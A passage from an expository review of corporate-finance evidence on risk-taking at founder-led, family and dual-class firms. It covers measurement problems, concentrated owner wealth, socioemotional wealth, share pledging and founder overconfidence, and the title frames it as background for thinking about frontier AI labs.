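# Risk-taking in founder-led and controlling-shareholder firms: the corporate-finance evidence and its bearing on frontier AI labs

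## Founder-led, family and dual-class firms, and how studies measure their risk

Most large listed companies in the United States have a hired chief executive who answers to many shareholders. In a sizeable minority, the founder still runs the company, or a family or parent company holds enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied whether these founders and controlling shareholders make firms bolder or more cautious, more inventive, and more likely to obey the law. This research now also matters for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because founders control several of them and their products could do harm far larger than the companies are worth.

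Decades of research have not settled whether controlled firms take more risk than others, and a good part of the disagreement comes from how studies define their terms. "Controlled firm" covers a software company controlled by its founder, a carmaker whose founding family owns less than one percent of it, and a subsidiary that its parent has partly sold to the public. "Risk" covers research budgets, debt, swings in profit and fines. One study can therefore be right that families borrow little while another is right that founders spend heavily on research.

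### Kinds of controlled firm

A founder-CEO is a chief executive who founded or co-founded the firm, which excludes heirs and managers who later bought the company. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, applied this definition to 2,327 large US listed firms between 1992 and 2002, mostly by reading executives' biographies in the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote. He found that 361 of the firms had a founder-CEO at some point in that period. Fewer than ten firms required a judgement call. For example, Fahlenbrach counts Warren Buffett as a founder because he turned Berkshire Hathaway, a textile company when he bought it, into a completely different business.

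"Family firm" is a much looser term, broadly meaning a firm in which the founder or the founder's relatives hold a large stake or sit on the board. Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra (2025), in *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?*, found 29 different yes-or-no definitions in 122 papers, with ownership thresholds ranging from a single share to more than half of all shares. Among Fortune 500 companies in 1994–2000, 37% count as family firms if a stake above 5% is enough, but the figure drops to 19% if the firm must also have passed to a later generation, and to 7% if several relatives must take part. Older counts of 30% and 42%, which *Family Ownership* (2020) traces to work from 1967 and 1972, used a threshold of 4–5% of the voting stock.

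Defining family firms by share ownership can misclassify them. Microsoft under Bill Gates passes any ordinary ownership test, though Gates never planned to hand the firm to his children. Suzuki fails such tests because the founding family has held under 1% of the shares on average for more than seventy years, yet nearly every chief executive has joined the family by marriage and adoption. How a study defines a family firm also affects its results. Villalonga and Amit (2006), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, found that family ownership adds value only when the founder serves as chief executive, or as chairman over a hired one. A study that pools founders with heirs therefore averages two groups that behave differently, and Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra attribute the contradictory findings on family firms' research spending to this pooling.

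A controlling shareholder is a person, family or company with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. A widely held firm has no such shareholder. More than half the votes is always enough, and a smaller share often is too, because scattered small investors seldom vote as a block. Bennedsen and colleagues put the minimum for US listed firms at as little as 5% of the shares. By that threshold, many firms that other researchers regard as widely held would count as controlled.

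A dual-class firm has two or more classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes. In American dual-class firms, the public usually buys shares with one vote each and insiders keep shares with ten. The insider can be a parent company rather than a founder. When Intel listed its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, it kept every ten-vote share and about 99% of the voting power.

Founder-led, family and dual-class firms overlap only partly. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) uses data on 3,290 operating companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025. When they listed, a founder was chief executive at 47% of the dual-class firms and 38% of the single-class firms. Single-class firms are far more numerous, however, so 774 of the 993 founder-CEOs took their companies public with one class of share. Adams and Ferreira also review two earlier studies.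 In a 2023 working paper, Anderson and colleagues found that a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class firms in a broad index of US companies. In a 2022 article, Field and Lowry classed only about a third of dual-class listings as founder firms, meaning that a founder was chief executive or chairman. The two figures are compatible because the samples differ and a founder can keep high-vote shares after giving up both posts.

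According to Adams and Ferreira, firms with unequal voting rights, known as dual-class firms, rose from about 10% of new US listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the rise came in the second half of the period, and it was steepest in technology, where the dual-class share rose from 8.6% of listings in 2000–2012 to 38.0% in 2013–2025. Dual-class firms were 1.6 percentage points more likely than single-class firms to list with a founder-CEO in the earlier period, and 11.9 points more likely in the later one.

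The percentage of new listings that are dual-class depends on which listings a researcher counts. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, a working paper they revised in August 2026, give a figure above 40% for 2025. Adams and Ferreira's average for 2013–2025 rises from 25.9% to 41.6% if they include the listings they had filtered out, many of them shell companies that have no business and go public in order to buy one. Most dual-class listings still come from outside technology, but the big founder-led technology companies dominate by market value.

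The first comprehensive panel of US dual-class firms, which Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built for 1995–2002, consisted largely of family and media companies. Its results may therefore be a poor guide to a software firm whose founder took it public in 2021.

### Votes, cash flow and the wedge

An ordinary share carries both cash-flow rights and voting rights. A shareholder's cash-flow rights are the percentage of the firm's profits and value that belongs to them, and their voting rights are the percentage of votes they can cast. The two percentages are equal when every share has one vote, but they differ under dual-class shares. The wedge is voting rights minus cash-flow rights, in percentage points.

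Take a founder who holds 20 million ten-vote shares while the public holds 80 million one-vote shares:

- Cash-flow rights: 20 million of 100 million shares, or 20%.
- Voting rights: 200 million of 280 million votes, or 71.4%.
- Wedge: 71.4 − 20 = 51.4 percentage points.

If a founder owns 20% of a firm's shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, the outside shareholders cannot outvote the founder. Yet if the firm loses $100 million on a failed project, they bear $80 million of the loss and the founder bears $20 million. A smaller stake would also give the founder a majority. If *s* is the founder's fraction of all shares, the founder has a majority whenever 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, so any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9.1%, is enough.

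Real wedges are often smaller than the one in the example. Insiders at the firms in the 1995–2002 panel held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash flow. Elon Musk holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX and about 42% of the cash flow.

Some researchers divide the percentage of votes by the percentage of cash flow instead of subtracting, which can change the result. Suppose the founder in the example sells half the stake and the sold shares become one-vote shares. The founder then has 10% of the cash flow and 52.6% of the votes (100 million of 190 million). The wedge has narrowed from 51.4 to 42.6 percentage points, but the ratio of votes to cash flow has risen from 3.6 to 5.3, so the choice of measure determines whether the founder appears more or less aligned with public shareholders. Adams and Ferreira object to composite measures because both the wedge and the ratio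 rise when a controller's votes increase or ownership falls, if the other stays fixed. An effect that a study attributes to voting power may therefore come from ownership.

### Measures of risk

Researchers distinguish between operating risk and financial risk. Operating risk is the uncertainty that comes from what a firm does, such as research or launching new products, while financial risk comes from how it funds itself, chiefly from debt and a lack of cash. The usual measures differ in how much of each they capture.

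| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of return on assets (yearly swings in profit divided by assets) | How steady the business is, mostly operating risk | Dangers that have not yet touched profits; swings that managers smooth out in the accounts |
| Volatility of the share price | Investors' changing view of the firm's whole future | The source of the swings, since debt and general market moves add to them; private companies altogether |
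| Research spending | Money committed to projects with uncertain results | Whether the projects are dangerous or merely expensive |
| Debt relative to assets | Financial risk | Everything about what the firm makes or does |
| Sudden price crashes | Bad news that reaches investors all at once, sometimes after managers sat on it | Slow declines |
| Violations and fines | Breaches of law that an authority found and recorded | Undetected breaches; harmful conduct that no law forbids |

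A firm can move in opposite directions on two of these measures at once. If it doubles its research budget and pays off its loans, it will look more cautious in a study of debt and bolder in a study of research spending. Much of the literature's evidence on risk also comes from studies of other questions, which interpret the measures differently. Fahlenbrach treats research and capital spending as investment decisions and notes that high spending might also be a sign of waste by an entrenched founder. Kim and colleagues count patents, the output of research, and treat them as evidence of the founder's effort. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, control for share-price volatility while they study performance.

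None of the six measures captures rare and very large harms to people outside the firm, partly because such events would seldom appear in the data. If one firm in 10,000 caused a catastrophe each year, Fahlenbrach's sample of 13,881 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) would contain one or two catastrophes. The 1,468 firm-years with a founder in charge would most likely contain none. Even if having a founder in charge doubled the risk, a sample of this size would probably not show it.

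Most of the measures also record only losses to the firm or its investors, and a larger sample would not fix this. Because a share price cannot fall below zero, a company worth $1 billion that does $100 billion of damage to others looks the same in price data as one that goes bankrupt without causing such damage.

### The selection problem and its remedies

Even after researchers settle on a definition and a measure, they face a selection problem, because firms that keep a founder or a controller already differ from those that do not. For example, founders may stay longest in young industries, where profits are volatile whoever is in charge. A study could then find that founder-led firms have more volatile profits even if founders do not cause the volatility.

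The bias can also make founder-led firms look steadier. Among the Fortune 500 firms that Adams and colleagues studied, founders were more likely to step down after either very good or very bad results. The firms that still have their founders would then be disproportionately those with uneventful records, and their apparent steadiness would have little to do with how founders behave.

Roberts and Whited (2011), in *Endogeneity in Empirical Corporate Finance*, a guide to research methods, set out the problem in notation that economists took over from statistics. Let *d* = 1 for a firm that gets the "treatment", here a founder-CEO, and *d* = 0 for a firm that does not. Each firm has two potential outcomes: *y*(1), say its volatility with a founder in charge, and *y*(0), its volatility under a hired executive. Nobody ever observes both for the same firm at the same time. Write E for an average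 and read the upright bar as "among firms with". The gap that a researcher can observe, the average of *y* at founder-led firms minus its average elsewhere, is then the sum of two parts:

- True effect of founders on the firms they run: E[*y*(1) − *y*(0) | *d* = 1]
- Selection bias: E[*y*(0) | *d* = 1] − E[*y*(0) | *d* = 0]

Selection bias is the difference between founder-led and other firms that would remain even if every founder left. If volatility averages 12 at founder-led firms and 8 at others, but the founder-led firms would have averaged 11 under hired executives, then founders cause 1 point of the observed 4-point gap and selection accounts for the other 3. Researchers cannot observe the 11, so every research design is a way of estimating it.

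Matching estimates how a founder-led firm would have fared under a hired chief executive. The researcher pairs each founder-led firm with one of similar size, industry and profitability that has a hired chief executive, then averages the differences in outcome. This works only if the paired firms are alike in everything else that affects the outcome, and researchers cannot match on what a founder privately knows about what is in the laboratory. Roberts and Whited regard matching as a useful check that will not by itself solve this problem. Matching also requires comparable firms, and the largest newly listed dual-class technology companies have hardly any single-class counterparts. In Adams and Ferreira's data, dual-class firms made up close to 95% of the market value of newly listed technology companies in 2025.

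An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes the chance that a founder is in charge and affects the outcome only through that. The researcher then uses only the part of founder control that this factor predicts. Adams and colleagues used the proportion of a firm's founders who had died and the number of founders it began with. Fahlenbrach used whether the company's name included a founder's name at listing and whether the firm was founded before 1940. Researchers can use data to confirm that such factors predict who runs the firm, but not that they affect the outcome in no other way, because any other effect would run through things nobody observes. Adams and Ferreira raise this doubt about a study that used company names to predict dual-class shares, since a name also signals the presence of a founder or family, which other research links directly to a firm's value. A founding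 date seems doubtful for a similar reason when the outcome is risk, since old firms may be steadier whoever runs them, so much depends on how well a study controls for age.

An instrument can mislead even when chance determines it. A 2007 study of family successions, which Roberts and Whited praise, used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child as its instrument, because the job is more likely to stay in the family if that child is a son. They add that a family with a first-born daughter may appoint her only if she is exceptionally able, in which case the method overstates the damage that family succession does. *Have Instrumental Variables Brought Us Closer to the Truth* (Jiang, 2017) surveyed 255 papers in the three leading finance journals and found that estimates with an instrument were on average nine times as large as those without, even where economic reasoning gave no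 reason to expect an increase. The founder effect that Adams and colleagues estimate also grew when they applied their instruments, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

Sudden deaths come closest to an experiment because they remove founders at times unrelated to the firm's results. Johnson and colleagues studied such deaths in 1985 and found that share prices tended to rise afterwards. Schwert suggested in the same year that prices would rise even if the founder had managed well, because a founder's death often breaks up a large block of votes and so makes a takeover more likely. This makes it hard to separate the effect of losing a founder-CEO from that of losing a controlling shareholder. Share-price studies also measure what investors expected in the days after the death, rather than the risks the firm went on to take.

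Studies of voting rights can also use firms that change their share structure. Kim and colleagues identified about 1,150 US firms that had dual-class shares at some time between 1971 and 2022. About 230 had adopted them after listing with a single class, and about 350 had given them up. The researchers compared each switching firm before and after the change with firms that kept their structure. Because owners choose when to switch, later differences could reflect their reasons for switching. Kim and colleagues respond that valuation and patents had followed parallel paths at switching and non-switching firms in the years beforehand. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that an owner switched because of something only the owner foresaw.

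## Owners with most of their wealth in one firm

Economists have long expected controlling shareholders with most of their wealth in one firm to run it more cautiously than the other shareholders would like. A $20 million loss that would be a minor setback for a founder with billions in other investments would be serious for one who owns little else. The argument depends on how much of the owner's wealth is in the firm, and the size of their stake can be a poor guide to this. A founder who owns 5% of a very large company may have nearly all their wealth in it, while a holding company that owns 60% of a small one may lose only a small part of its assets if that company fails.

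### Why concentrated wealth should make owners cautious

An investor with money in hundreds of companies can mostly ignore setbacks specific to one of them, such as a failed product or a lost lawsuit, because good luck at the others offsets them. They therefore want each firm to take on any project with a high enough expected return, even if the result is very uncertain. An owner with nearly all their wealth in one firm has little else to offset a bad result.

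The mean-variance formula, a standard tool for choosing investments, makes this precise. It values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for volatility:

value = expected return − (*a*/2) × volatility²

Here *a* measures the investor's risk aversion. Suppose an owner keeps a fraction *w* of their wealth in the firm and the rest in a safe asset. If the firm's expected return rises by one percentage point, the owner's expected return rises by *w* points. The owner's volatility is *w* times the firm's, so squaring it in the penalty gives a factor of *w*².

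Now suppose a project would add 2 percentage points to the firm's expected return and raise its volatility from 20% to 30%. The square of volatility rises from 0.04 to 0.09, an increase of 0.05. With risk aversion of 2, the project is worth this much to the owner:

0.02*w* − 0.05*w*²

The benefit grows in proportion to *w* and the penalty in proportion to *w*², so the penalty overtakes the benefit as the owner's wealth becomes more concentrated in the firm.

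| Share of wealth in the firm | Benefit (points of return) | Penalty (points of return) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 4.05 | −2.25 |

An owner with 10% of their wealth in the firm accepts the project, and one with 90% refuses it; the cutoff is 40%. For the same increase in volatility, the first owner would accept any extra return above 0.5 points, while the second would want more than 4.5 points, so they disagree about every project with an extra return between those two figures.

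The switching point depends on risk aversion, which researchers can't observe directly. It rises to 80% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to 20% if it is 4. A founder with low risk aversion and all their wealth in the firm may therefore take projects that a more risk-averse, moderately diversified heir would refuse.

The formula assumes that the owner's other assets are safe, or at least move independently of the firm, and that the owner can neither sell the stake nor insure it. It also assumes that the owner looks only one period ahead, cares only about money and dislikes volatility from good surprises as much as from bad ones. Volatility is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole firm adds only about 0.001 to squared volatility, a fiftieth of what the project above adds. An owner who followed the formula could therefore refuse an ordinary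 new product but accept a small chance of ruin.

Founding families keep far more of their wealth in their firms than they should under the formula. *The Family Firm Ownership Puzzle* (Anderson, Karim and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of it to US listed companies, using volatility of about 49% for a single share and 19% for a diversified portfolio. On those figures, a family should keep about 3% of its investable wealth in its own firm, but the average is about 70%. A family with a $1.5 billion stake would need to get another $700 million out of the firm to make that concentration worthwhile.

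Their explanation is that families know their own firm well but are unsure how volatile other investments might be. In their model, a family puts half its wealth into its firm if it thinks the firm would be no more volatile than a diversified portfolio in the worst case. If this is right, many owners with concentrated wealth feel safer than an outsider would in their place, and so have less reason for caution than the formula implies.

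The same researchers compared 100 families that sold out with similar families that stayed. Richer and more risk-averse families were less likely to sell, although the researchers measured risk aversion crudely, by whether women of the family sat on the board or held large stakes. This suggests that family firms may be cautious partly because of selection, as the bolder families have sold out.

### Diversified and undiversified owners in Europe

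Until 2011, most studies guessed how diversified owners were from the size of their stakes. Some assumed that large shareholders were diversified and others that they were not. In *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011) reconstructed the portfolios of the largest shareholders in 46,691 firms, almost 95% of them private, across 30 European countries. They traced ownership through chains of companies to the final owner, who controlled 64% of the votes on average, and then counted the other firms in which that owner held shares. More than half of these owners held shares in only one firm, but one held shares in 972.

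The study measured risk as the volatility of a firm's return on assets between 1999 and 2007, after subtracting the average return for its country and industry. Moving from the first to the third quartile of owner diversification, roughly a ninefold increase in the number of firms held, was associated with 7.8% higher volatility, or a rise from 5.4 to 5.8 percentage points for an average firm. The effect is modest, but among the other firm characteristics in the analysis, only size had a larger one. Firms with diversified owners were also less likely to survive five years.

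These owners could simply have bought riskier firms, so Faccio and colleagues also looked at how volatility changed as the same owner became more or less diversified. The effect shrank to 5.4%. On two other measures of diversification, it shrank to between 3% and 4%, and the statistical evidence was weak.

The study also covers 84 successions in which an heir with the same surname replaced the largest shareholder. Volatility fell from 4.1 to 3.5 points at these firms, while it rose slightly at similar firms without a succession. But the heirs were only slightly less diversified than the people they replaced, holding shares in an average of 3.8 firms rather than 4.1. Based on the study's main estimate, that difference should lower volatility by only about 0.02 points. Most of the 0.6-point fall must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the heirs were more cautious or had less freedom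 to act.

Acquisitions provide better evidence. When an owner made a large purchase, the volatility of the owner's other firms rose from an average of 5.0 points to 5.5, across 2,185 acquirers. If owners only picked firms that suited their taste for risk, a purchase would give them no reason to change how their existing firms were run. But the test has no comparison group of owners who bought nothing, so some of the rise could have happened anyway.

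Finally, the researchers used the diversification of other owners in the same country and industry as an instrument. This made the estimated effect about nine times as large, which matches the average inflation Jiang found in her survey of studies that use instruments. The original estimate, a rise of less than a tenth, is more believable.

The study's results are also a reason to distrust research that uses stake size as a stand-in for concentrated wealth. Owners with larger stakes were less diversified, but the correlation was only −0.31. Among equally diversified owners, those with larger stakes ran slightly *more* volatile firms.

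### Owners who sold shares but kept control

The European data seldom separate a change in an owner's portfolio from a change of owner. Some American companies that switched from one class of shares to two after listing come closer, because insiders who keep high-vote shares can sell much of their stake without losing control. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 of these recapitalisations and found that risk rose to industry norms after the insiders sold down. The same people remained in charge, so a new controller's temperament cannot explain the change. The rise stopped at the industry norm, which fits the idea that the insiders had been holding risk down.

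However, the insiders chose when to recapitalise, and they may have sold because they were already planning riskier projects. Selling also widened the gap between their votes and their cash-flow rights, which could also have encouraged risk because other shareholders now bore more of any loss. The 142 cases can't fully separate these explanations. Adams and Ferreira cite another finding from the same study, that a change of control became more likely after insiders reduced their cash-flow rights but kept their votes. This may be because insiders with less money in the firm are more willing to give up control.

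### Currency risk, hedging and debt

Researchers who study family firms rarely observe the family's other assets, so they assume the family is undiversified and look for decisions in which caution would show. In *Are founding families less willing to bear risk?*, Anderson, Bergbrant and colleagues (2023) examined exchange-rate exposure because a family can reduce it fairly easily by doing less business abroad or avoiding unstable currencies. They found lower exposure at family firms, whether the chief executive was a descendant or an outsider. Exposure was lower still where more relatives depended on the firm's wealth, and where the family held more votes than its shares alone would give it.

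The link with the number of relatives suggests that families were protecting their wealth, since a general dislike of foreign business would not obviously depend on the number of heirs. *Family Firms Are Risk-Averse*, a summary from the Fox School at Temple University, where Ronald Anderson is a dean, points out that outside shareholders might have preferred the riskier strategy but lacked the power to choose it. However, the evidence covers a narrow kind of risk, and a family that avoids volatile currencies could still bet heavily on new technology at home.

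Firms can also reduce such risks by hedging, for example with contracts that fix a future exchange rate. *Corporate Hedging, Family Firms, and CEO Identity* (2022) found more hedging from 2009 to 2018 at listed Italian firms run by a family member. It attributed this less to undiversified wealth than to insiders knowing more than investors. American evidence fits the wealth explanation better. *Do Family Owners Use Firm Hedging Policy to Hedge Personal Undiversified Wealth Risk?* found that hedging raised the value of non-family firms but not of family firms. That is what one would expect if the hedging served the family, because diversified shareholders gain little from protection against losses that their other holdings already offset.

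Debt is the most heavily studied of these decisions. It makes bankruptcy more likely, so an undiversified owner has a reason to avoid it. But a family that needs money may prefer a loan to a share issue, because new shares dilute its votes. Hansen and Block (2021), in *Public family firms and capital structure*, combined 869 estimates from 613 studies of listed firms in 48 countries and found that family firms had slightly less debt on average. Studies found less debt at family firms in Germany, France and Chile, more in Canada, Italy and Australia, and mixed results in the United States.

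The legal system accounts for some of this variation. Family firms borrowed more, relative to other firms, where minority shareholders had stronger rights, and less where creditors did. A family that worried only about bankruptcy would have little reason to respond to minority shareholders' rights, but one that wanted to keep control would borrow when new shareholders could challenge it and avoid debt when lenders could. Hansen and Block conclude that families act on both motives. Low debt is therefore weak evidence that a family dislikes risk in general.

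*Risk aversion in family firms* (Hiebl, 2013) reviewed 29 papers and found that most described family firms as more risk-averse than other firms, though some reported that families took irrational risks to keep control. Counting papers doesn't measure the size of the difference.

### Why families sometimes accept more danger

The mean-variance formula assumes that owners care only about money. Many families also value their firm because it carries their name, employs their children or gives them standing in their town. Researchers call this non-financial value socioemotional wealth. Families usually lose much of it when they give up control, even if the buyer pays a fair price.

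Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, used this idea to challenge the view that family firms are simply cautious. Much of the earlier work they summarise supported that view. At 276 Spanish newspapers, for example, family owners were more likely than others to dismiss top executives as results became more variable. One American study found that firms run by founding families had less than a third as much debt relative to assets as similar firms with outside managers.

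They distinguished two kinds of risk. Performance hazard is the chance that the firm fails or falls short of its targets. Venturing risk is the uncertainty a firm takes on when it tries something new in the hope of doing better. They predicted that families would accept more performance hazard if this kept them in control, but would avoid venturing risk. The prediction draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people will gamble to avoid a certain loss, in this case handing over the firm.

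"Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-Controlled Firms" tested this on 1,237 family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain over 54 years. Each mill could join a cooperative, which lowered its business risk but ended the family's control, or stay independent at much greater risk. Families were more reluctant than other owners to give up control, and founding families that still ran their mills were the most reluctant. Families were less reluctant once the extended family had taken over, and less reluctant still once they had hired outside managers. The independent family mills also avoided business decisions that would have made their results more variable.

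One motive can produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose a mill is worth 100 in money to the family that owns it, and control is worth another 30 to them. Joining the cooperative secures the 100 but gives up the 30. Staying independent carries a 20% chance of failure, in which the family loses everything.

- Money alone: independence is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the family should join.
- Money and control: independence is worth 0.8 × 130 = 104, so the family should stay out.

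Suppose the independent mill could launch a product that would raise its value to 108 if it survives but raise its chance of failure to 25%. The launch would increase the mill's expected monetary value from 80 to 0.75 × 108 = 81, but with the family's value on control included, the total would fall from 104 to 0.75 × (108 + 30) = 103.5. The family therefore rejects the launch because of a five-point increase in the chance of failure, even though it accepts a 20% chance of ruin to keep the mill. A value on control that disappears if the firm fails is enough to explain both choices, without risk aversion or prospect theory.

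The olive mills suit this argument unusually well because the safe choice and the choice that kept control were plainly different. A family reluctant to join a cooperative may also have had financial reasons, such as believing it could run the mill more profitably itself. That belief could be strongest among founders, so the pattern across generations does not show which motive mattered.

### Contrary results and how to reconcile them

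Other studies find family firms bolder in their ordinary business too. Neckebrouck, Schulze and Zellweger, in *Are Family Firms Good Employers?*, followed 14,961 private Belgian firms over 19 years. Family firms invested more, paid out less in dividends and tolerated more risk than other firms, and this did not fade as they aged. The low dividends are hard to square with the diversification argument, since an owner worried about having everything in one firm could take money out and invest it elsewhere. (The same firms paid their employees less and trained them less, so the researchers do not portray them as generous stewards in every respect.)

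A comparison of 1,306 listed family firms in China between 2010 and 2018 gave a similar result, with more volatile profits where the controlling owner held a larger stake. An American study by Anderson and Reeb in 2003 had also linked founding families' large stakes to higher operating risk.

None of these results refutes the diversification argument, because none of the studies measures how much of the owner's wealth is in the firm. The Chinese comparison is between family firms with larger and smaller stakes, and an owner with a large stake can have many other assets. The Belgian comparison is between family firms and non-family private firms, which often have undiversified owners too if they resemble the European firms that Faccio and colleagues studied. It may then show only what families do differently from other undiversified owners, not the effect of undiversified wealth.

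The studies also measure different risks. Mismetti, Sangermano and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the multiple facets of risk in family firms*, reviewed 291 articles and found that each discipline defined risk differently. Entrepreneurship researchers often study a general willingness to take chances. Finance researchers tend to study the relation between risk and return or the danger that families exploit minority shareholders, while management researchers tend to study uncertain strategic choices.

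Much of the conflict between these findings would disappear if families mainly avoided risks that could make them lose control of the firm. A family that reinvests its profits in a new factory takes operating risk without giving outsiders any power over the firm. If it borrows for the factory, a bad year could give lenders control. Such a family would invest heavily, pay small dividends and borrow little where creditors have strong rights, which matches both the Belgian results and the debt studies. It might spend either more or less on research, because the returns are uncertain but the firm can fund the work from profits.

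The weakness of this explanation is that almost any decision can look like a defence of control after the fact. Researchers therefore need to specify in advance which choices threaten control, as the olive-mill study did. A decisive test would also need data on the owner's whole portfolio, with separate measures of new ventures, debt and failure for the same firms. Researchers could then check whether owners take more risk when their other wealth grows and their control stays the same. The American recapitalisations come close to such a test, but they also change the owner's share of the firm.

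### Loans secured on the owner's shares

An owner who wants cash without giving up votes can borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which is called share pledging. The lender can sell the pledged shares if the owner doesn't repay. The loan gives the owner cash but doesn't reduce their exposure to the firm.

Suppose a founder has $10 billion in shares and nothing else, so *w* is 1. Selling $2 billion of shares and investing the money elsewhere would reduce *w* to 0.8. Borrowing $2 billion and investing it elsewhere would leave *w* at 1, because the founder would still have $10 billion in shares and a net worth of $10 billion. If the founder spent the loan instead, net worth would fall to $8 billion and *w* would rise to 1.25. In the example of the project that raises volatility from 20% to 30%, the founder would demand an extra return of 5 points before any of these transactions,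 4 points after the sale, and 6.25 points after spending the loan.

Pledging also makes temporary falls in the share price dangerous. Suppose the founder pledges $4 billion of shares for the $2 billion loan, and the lender requires the pledged shares to be worth at least 1.5 times the debt. If the price falls by more than 25%, the lender can demand repayment or more security (a margin call). If the founder can't provide either, the lender may sell the shares, which can push the price down further. The founder then loses the shares and their votes, even if the price later recovers. If yearly returns follow a bell curve around zero, raising volatility from 20% to 30% roughly doubles the chance of ending the year more than 25% down, from 11% to 20%. A founder in this position has a motive to avoid risky projects, delay bad news or have the company buy back its own shares.

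The terms of the loan can reverse the incentive. If the lender has a claim only on the pledged shares, the founder can default and keep the $2 billion when the shares are worth less than that. Volatility then becomes more attractive to the founder, because the lender bears the worst losses while the founder keeps the gains.

Evidence from Taiwan suggests that pledging shares makes insiders more cautious. In *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral for Personal Loans*, Dou, Masulis and Zein (2019) used a regulatory change that reduced pledging and concluded that pledging had lowered shareholder wealth. Firms whose insiders pledged shares took less risk in their investments, but margin calls made their share prices more likely to crash.

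## Founders as chief executives: investment, innovation and the spread of results

Founders who still run their firms usually own far more of them than hired chief executives do. Among the large US firms that Fahlenbrach studied, founder-CEOs held 11.1% of the shares on average and other chief executives held 2.1%. The founder-led firms spent more on research, buildings and equipment, and their share prices fluctuated more, even though concentrated wealth alone should make founders more cautious.

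### Why founders might run a firm differently

Founders have usually known the firm's technology and engineers from the start. This should help them choose between research projects and keep good researchers, so their firms should get more from each dollar of research, but it gives them no particular reason to take more risk.

They also stay longer. Founder-CEOs in Fahlenbrach's sample had been in office for 16.4 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for other CEOs. Research lowers profits now, and an executive who expects to leave soon may be gone when it pays off. A founder can wait for the payoff, and many think of the firm as their life's work.

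Overconfidence would raise spending too. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of earning $400 million. It should earn $80 million on average, so the firm should turn it down. A founder who puts the chance at 30% expects $120 million and goes ahead. A researcher who sees only that the budget rose can't tell patience from overconfidence. Later returns should show the difference, because a patient founder's extra projects should make money on average, while an overconfident founder's should lose money.

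Power, by contrast, changes how easily others can stop founders rather than what founders want to do. A hired chief executive has to persuade a board that can dismiss them, whereas a founder often has a large block of votes and is harder to remove. The firm's decisions then directly reflect the founder's judgement, whether good or bad. Power should therefore widen the range of results among founder-led firms without making them better or worse on average.

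### Evidence that founders are overconfident

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed firms, between 2008 and 2012. They define overconfidence as a tendency to overrate one's abilities, judgement or prospects and to underestimate risk. Earlier surveys had found overconfidence among the founders of small start-ups, but founders who succeed in running a large company might have lost it or never had it.

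The founders of large companies were more optimistic on all four of the study's measures. They used fewer negative words on Twitter and in conference calls with investors, and were more likely to publish earnings forecasts that proved too high. They also tended to keep share options they could already have exercised at a profit, which suggests they expected the share price to keep rising.

Tone is the weakest of these measures, since a founder might sound cheerful to recruit staff or attract investors. The forecasts are better evidence because Lee, Hwang and Chen could compare them with the firms' later earnings. The options are also informative, because someone with much of their wealth in one firm has good reason to exercise profitable options and sell the shares. A founder who keeps the options is passing up a chance to diversify.

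However, measures based on options and forecasts may also pick up traits other than overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared a widely used option measure with detailed personality assessments of chief executives. Executives who held on to their options had many of the traits usually associated with overconfidence, but they also had lower general ability. Measures based on earnings forecasts showed the same pattern. Some of the gap between founders and hired executives could therefore reflect weaker management skills among founders.

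Optimism may also benefit shareholders. Deshmukh, Goel and Howe (2021), in *When Do Optimistic CEOs Enhance Firm Value?*, estimate that it adds about 17–23% to a firm's value, and that a benefit is more likely in risky firms and competitive industries. One possible reason is that optimism offsets the caution of an undiversified executive, who would otherwise refuse some worthwhile projects. This estimate also relies on option behaviour, so it has the same weakness as the other estimates.

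*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* links overconfidence to risk more directly, using a large survey of Chinese chief executives. Founders took more risks than hired executives, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The link between founder status and risk-taking was weaker where the chief executive also chaired the board. This fits poorly with the idea that founders take more risk because nobody can stop them, since a founder who chairs the board should have more freedom to act.

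### Research, capital spending and share returns

Fahlenbrach's best-known finding is that founder-led firms spend up to 22% more on research and up to 38% more on capital investment. Both figures come from comparing founders with their own successors, in a sample that included 123 handovers from a founder to a non-founder. Each year, founders spent about 1.2 percentage points more of the firm's assets on research than their successors did, where the sample average was 5.3%. They spent 2.4 points more on capital investment, where the average was 6.2%, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker.

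Comparing people who ran the same firm removes permanent differences between firms, such as industry, but the founder nearly always comes first, when the firm is younger. Fahlenbrach's method accounts for trends that all firms share, but a young firm's research budget may shrink faster than an old one's as its other assets grow. Some founders may also step down because the best opportunities have run out. In either case, research would have fallen even if the founder had stayed.

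To deal with this, Fahlenbrach also used his two instruments, a founder's name in the company's name and a founding date before 1940. The date stands in for whether the founders are still alive, and only one of the 753 oldest firms had a founder as chief executive. In his regressions for firm value, a founder's name raised the chance of a founder-CEO by about 7 percentage points, and an early founding date lowered it by about 14.

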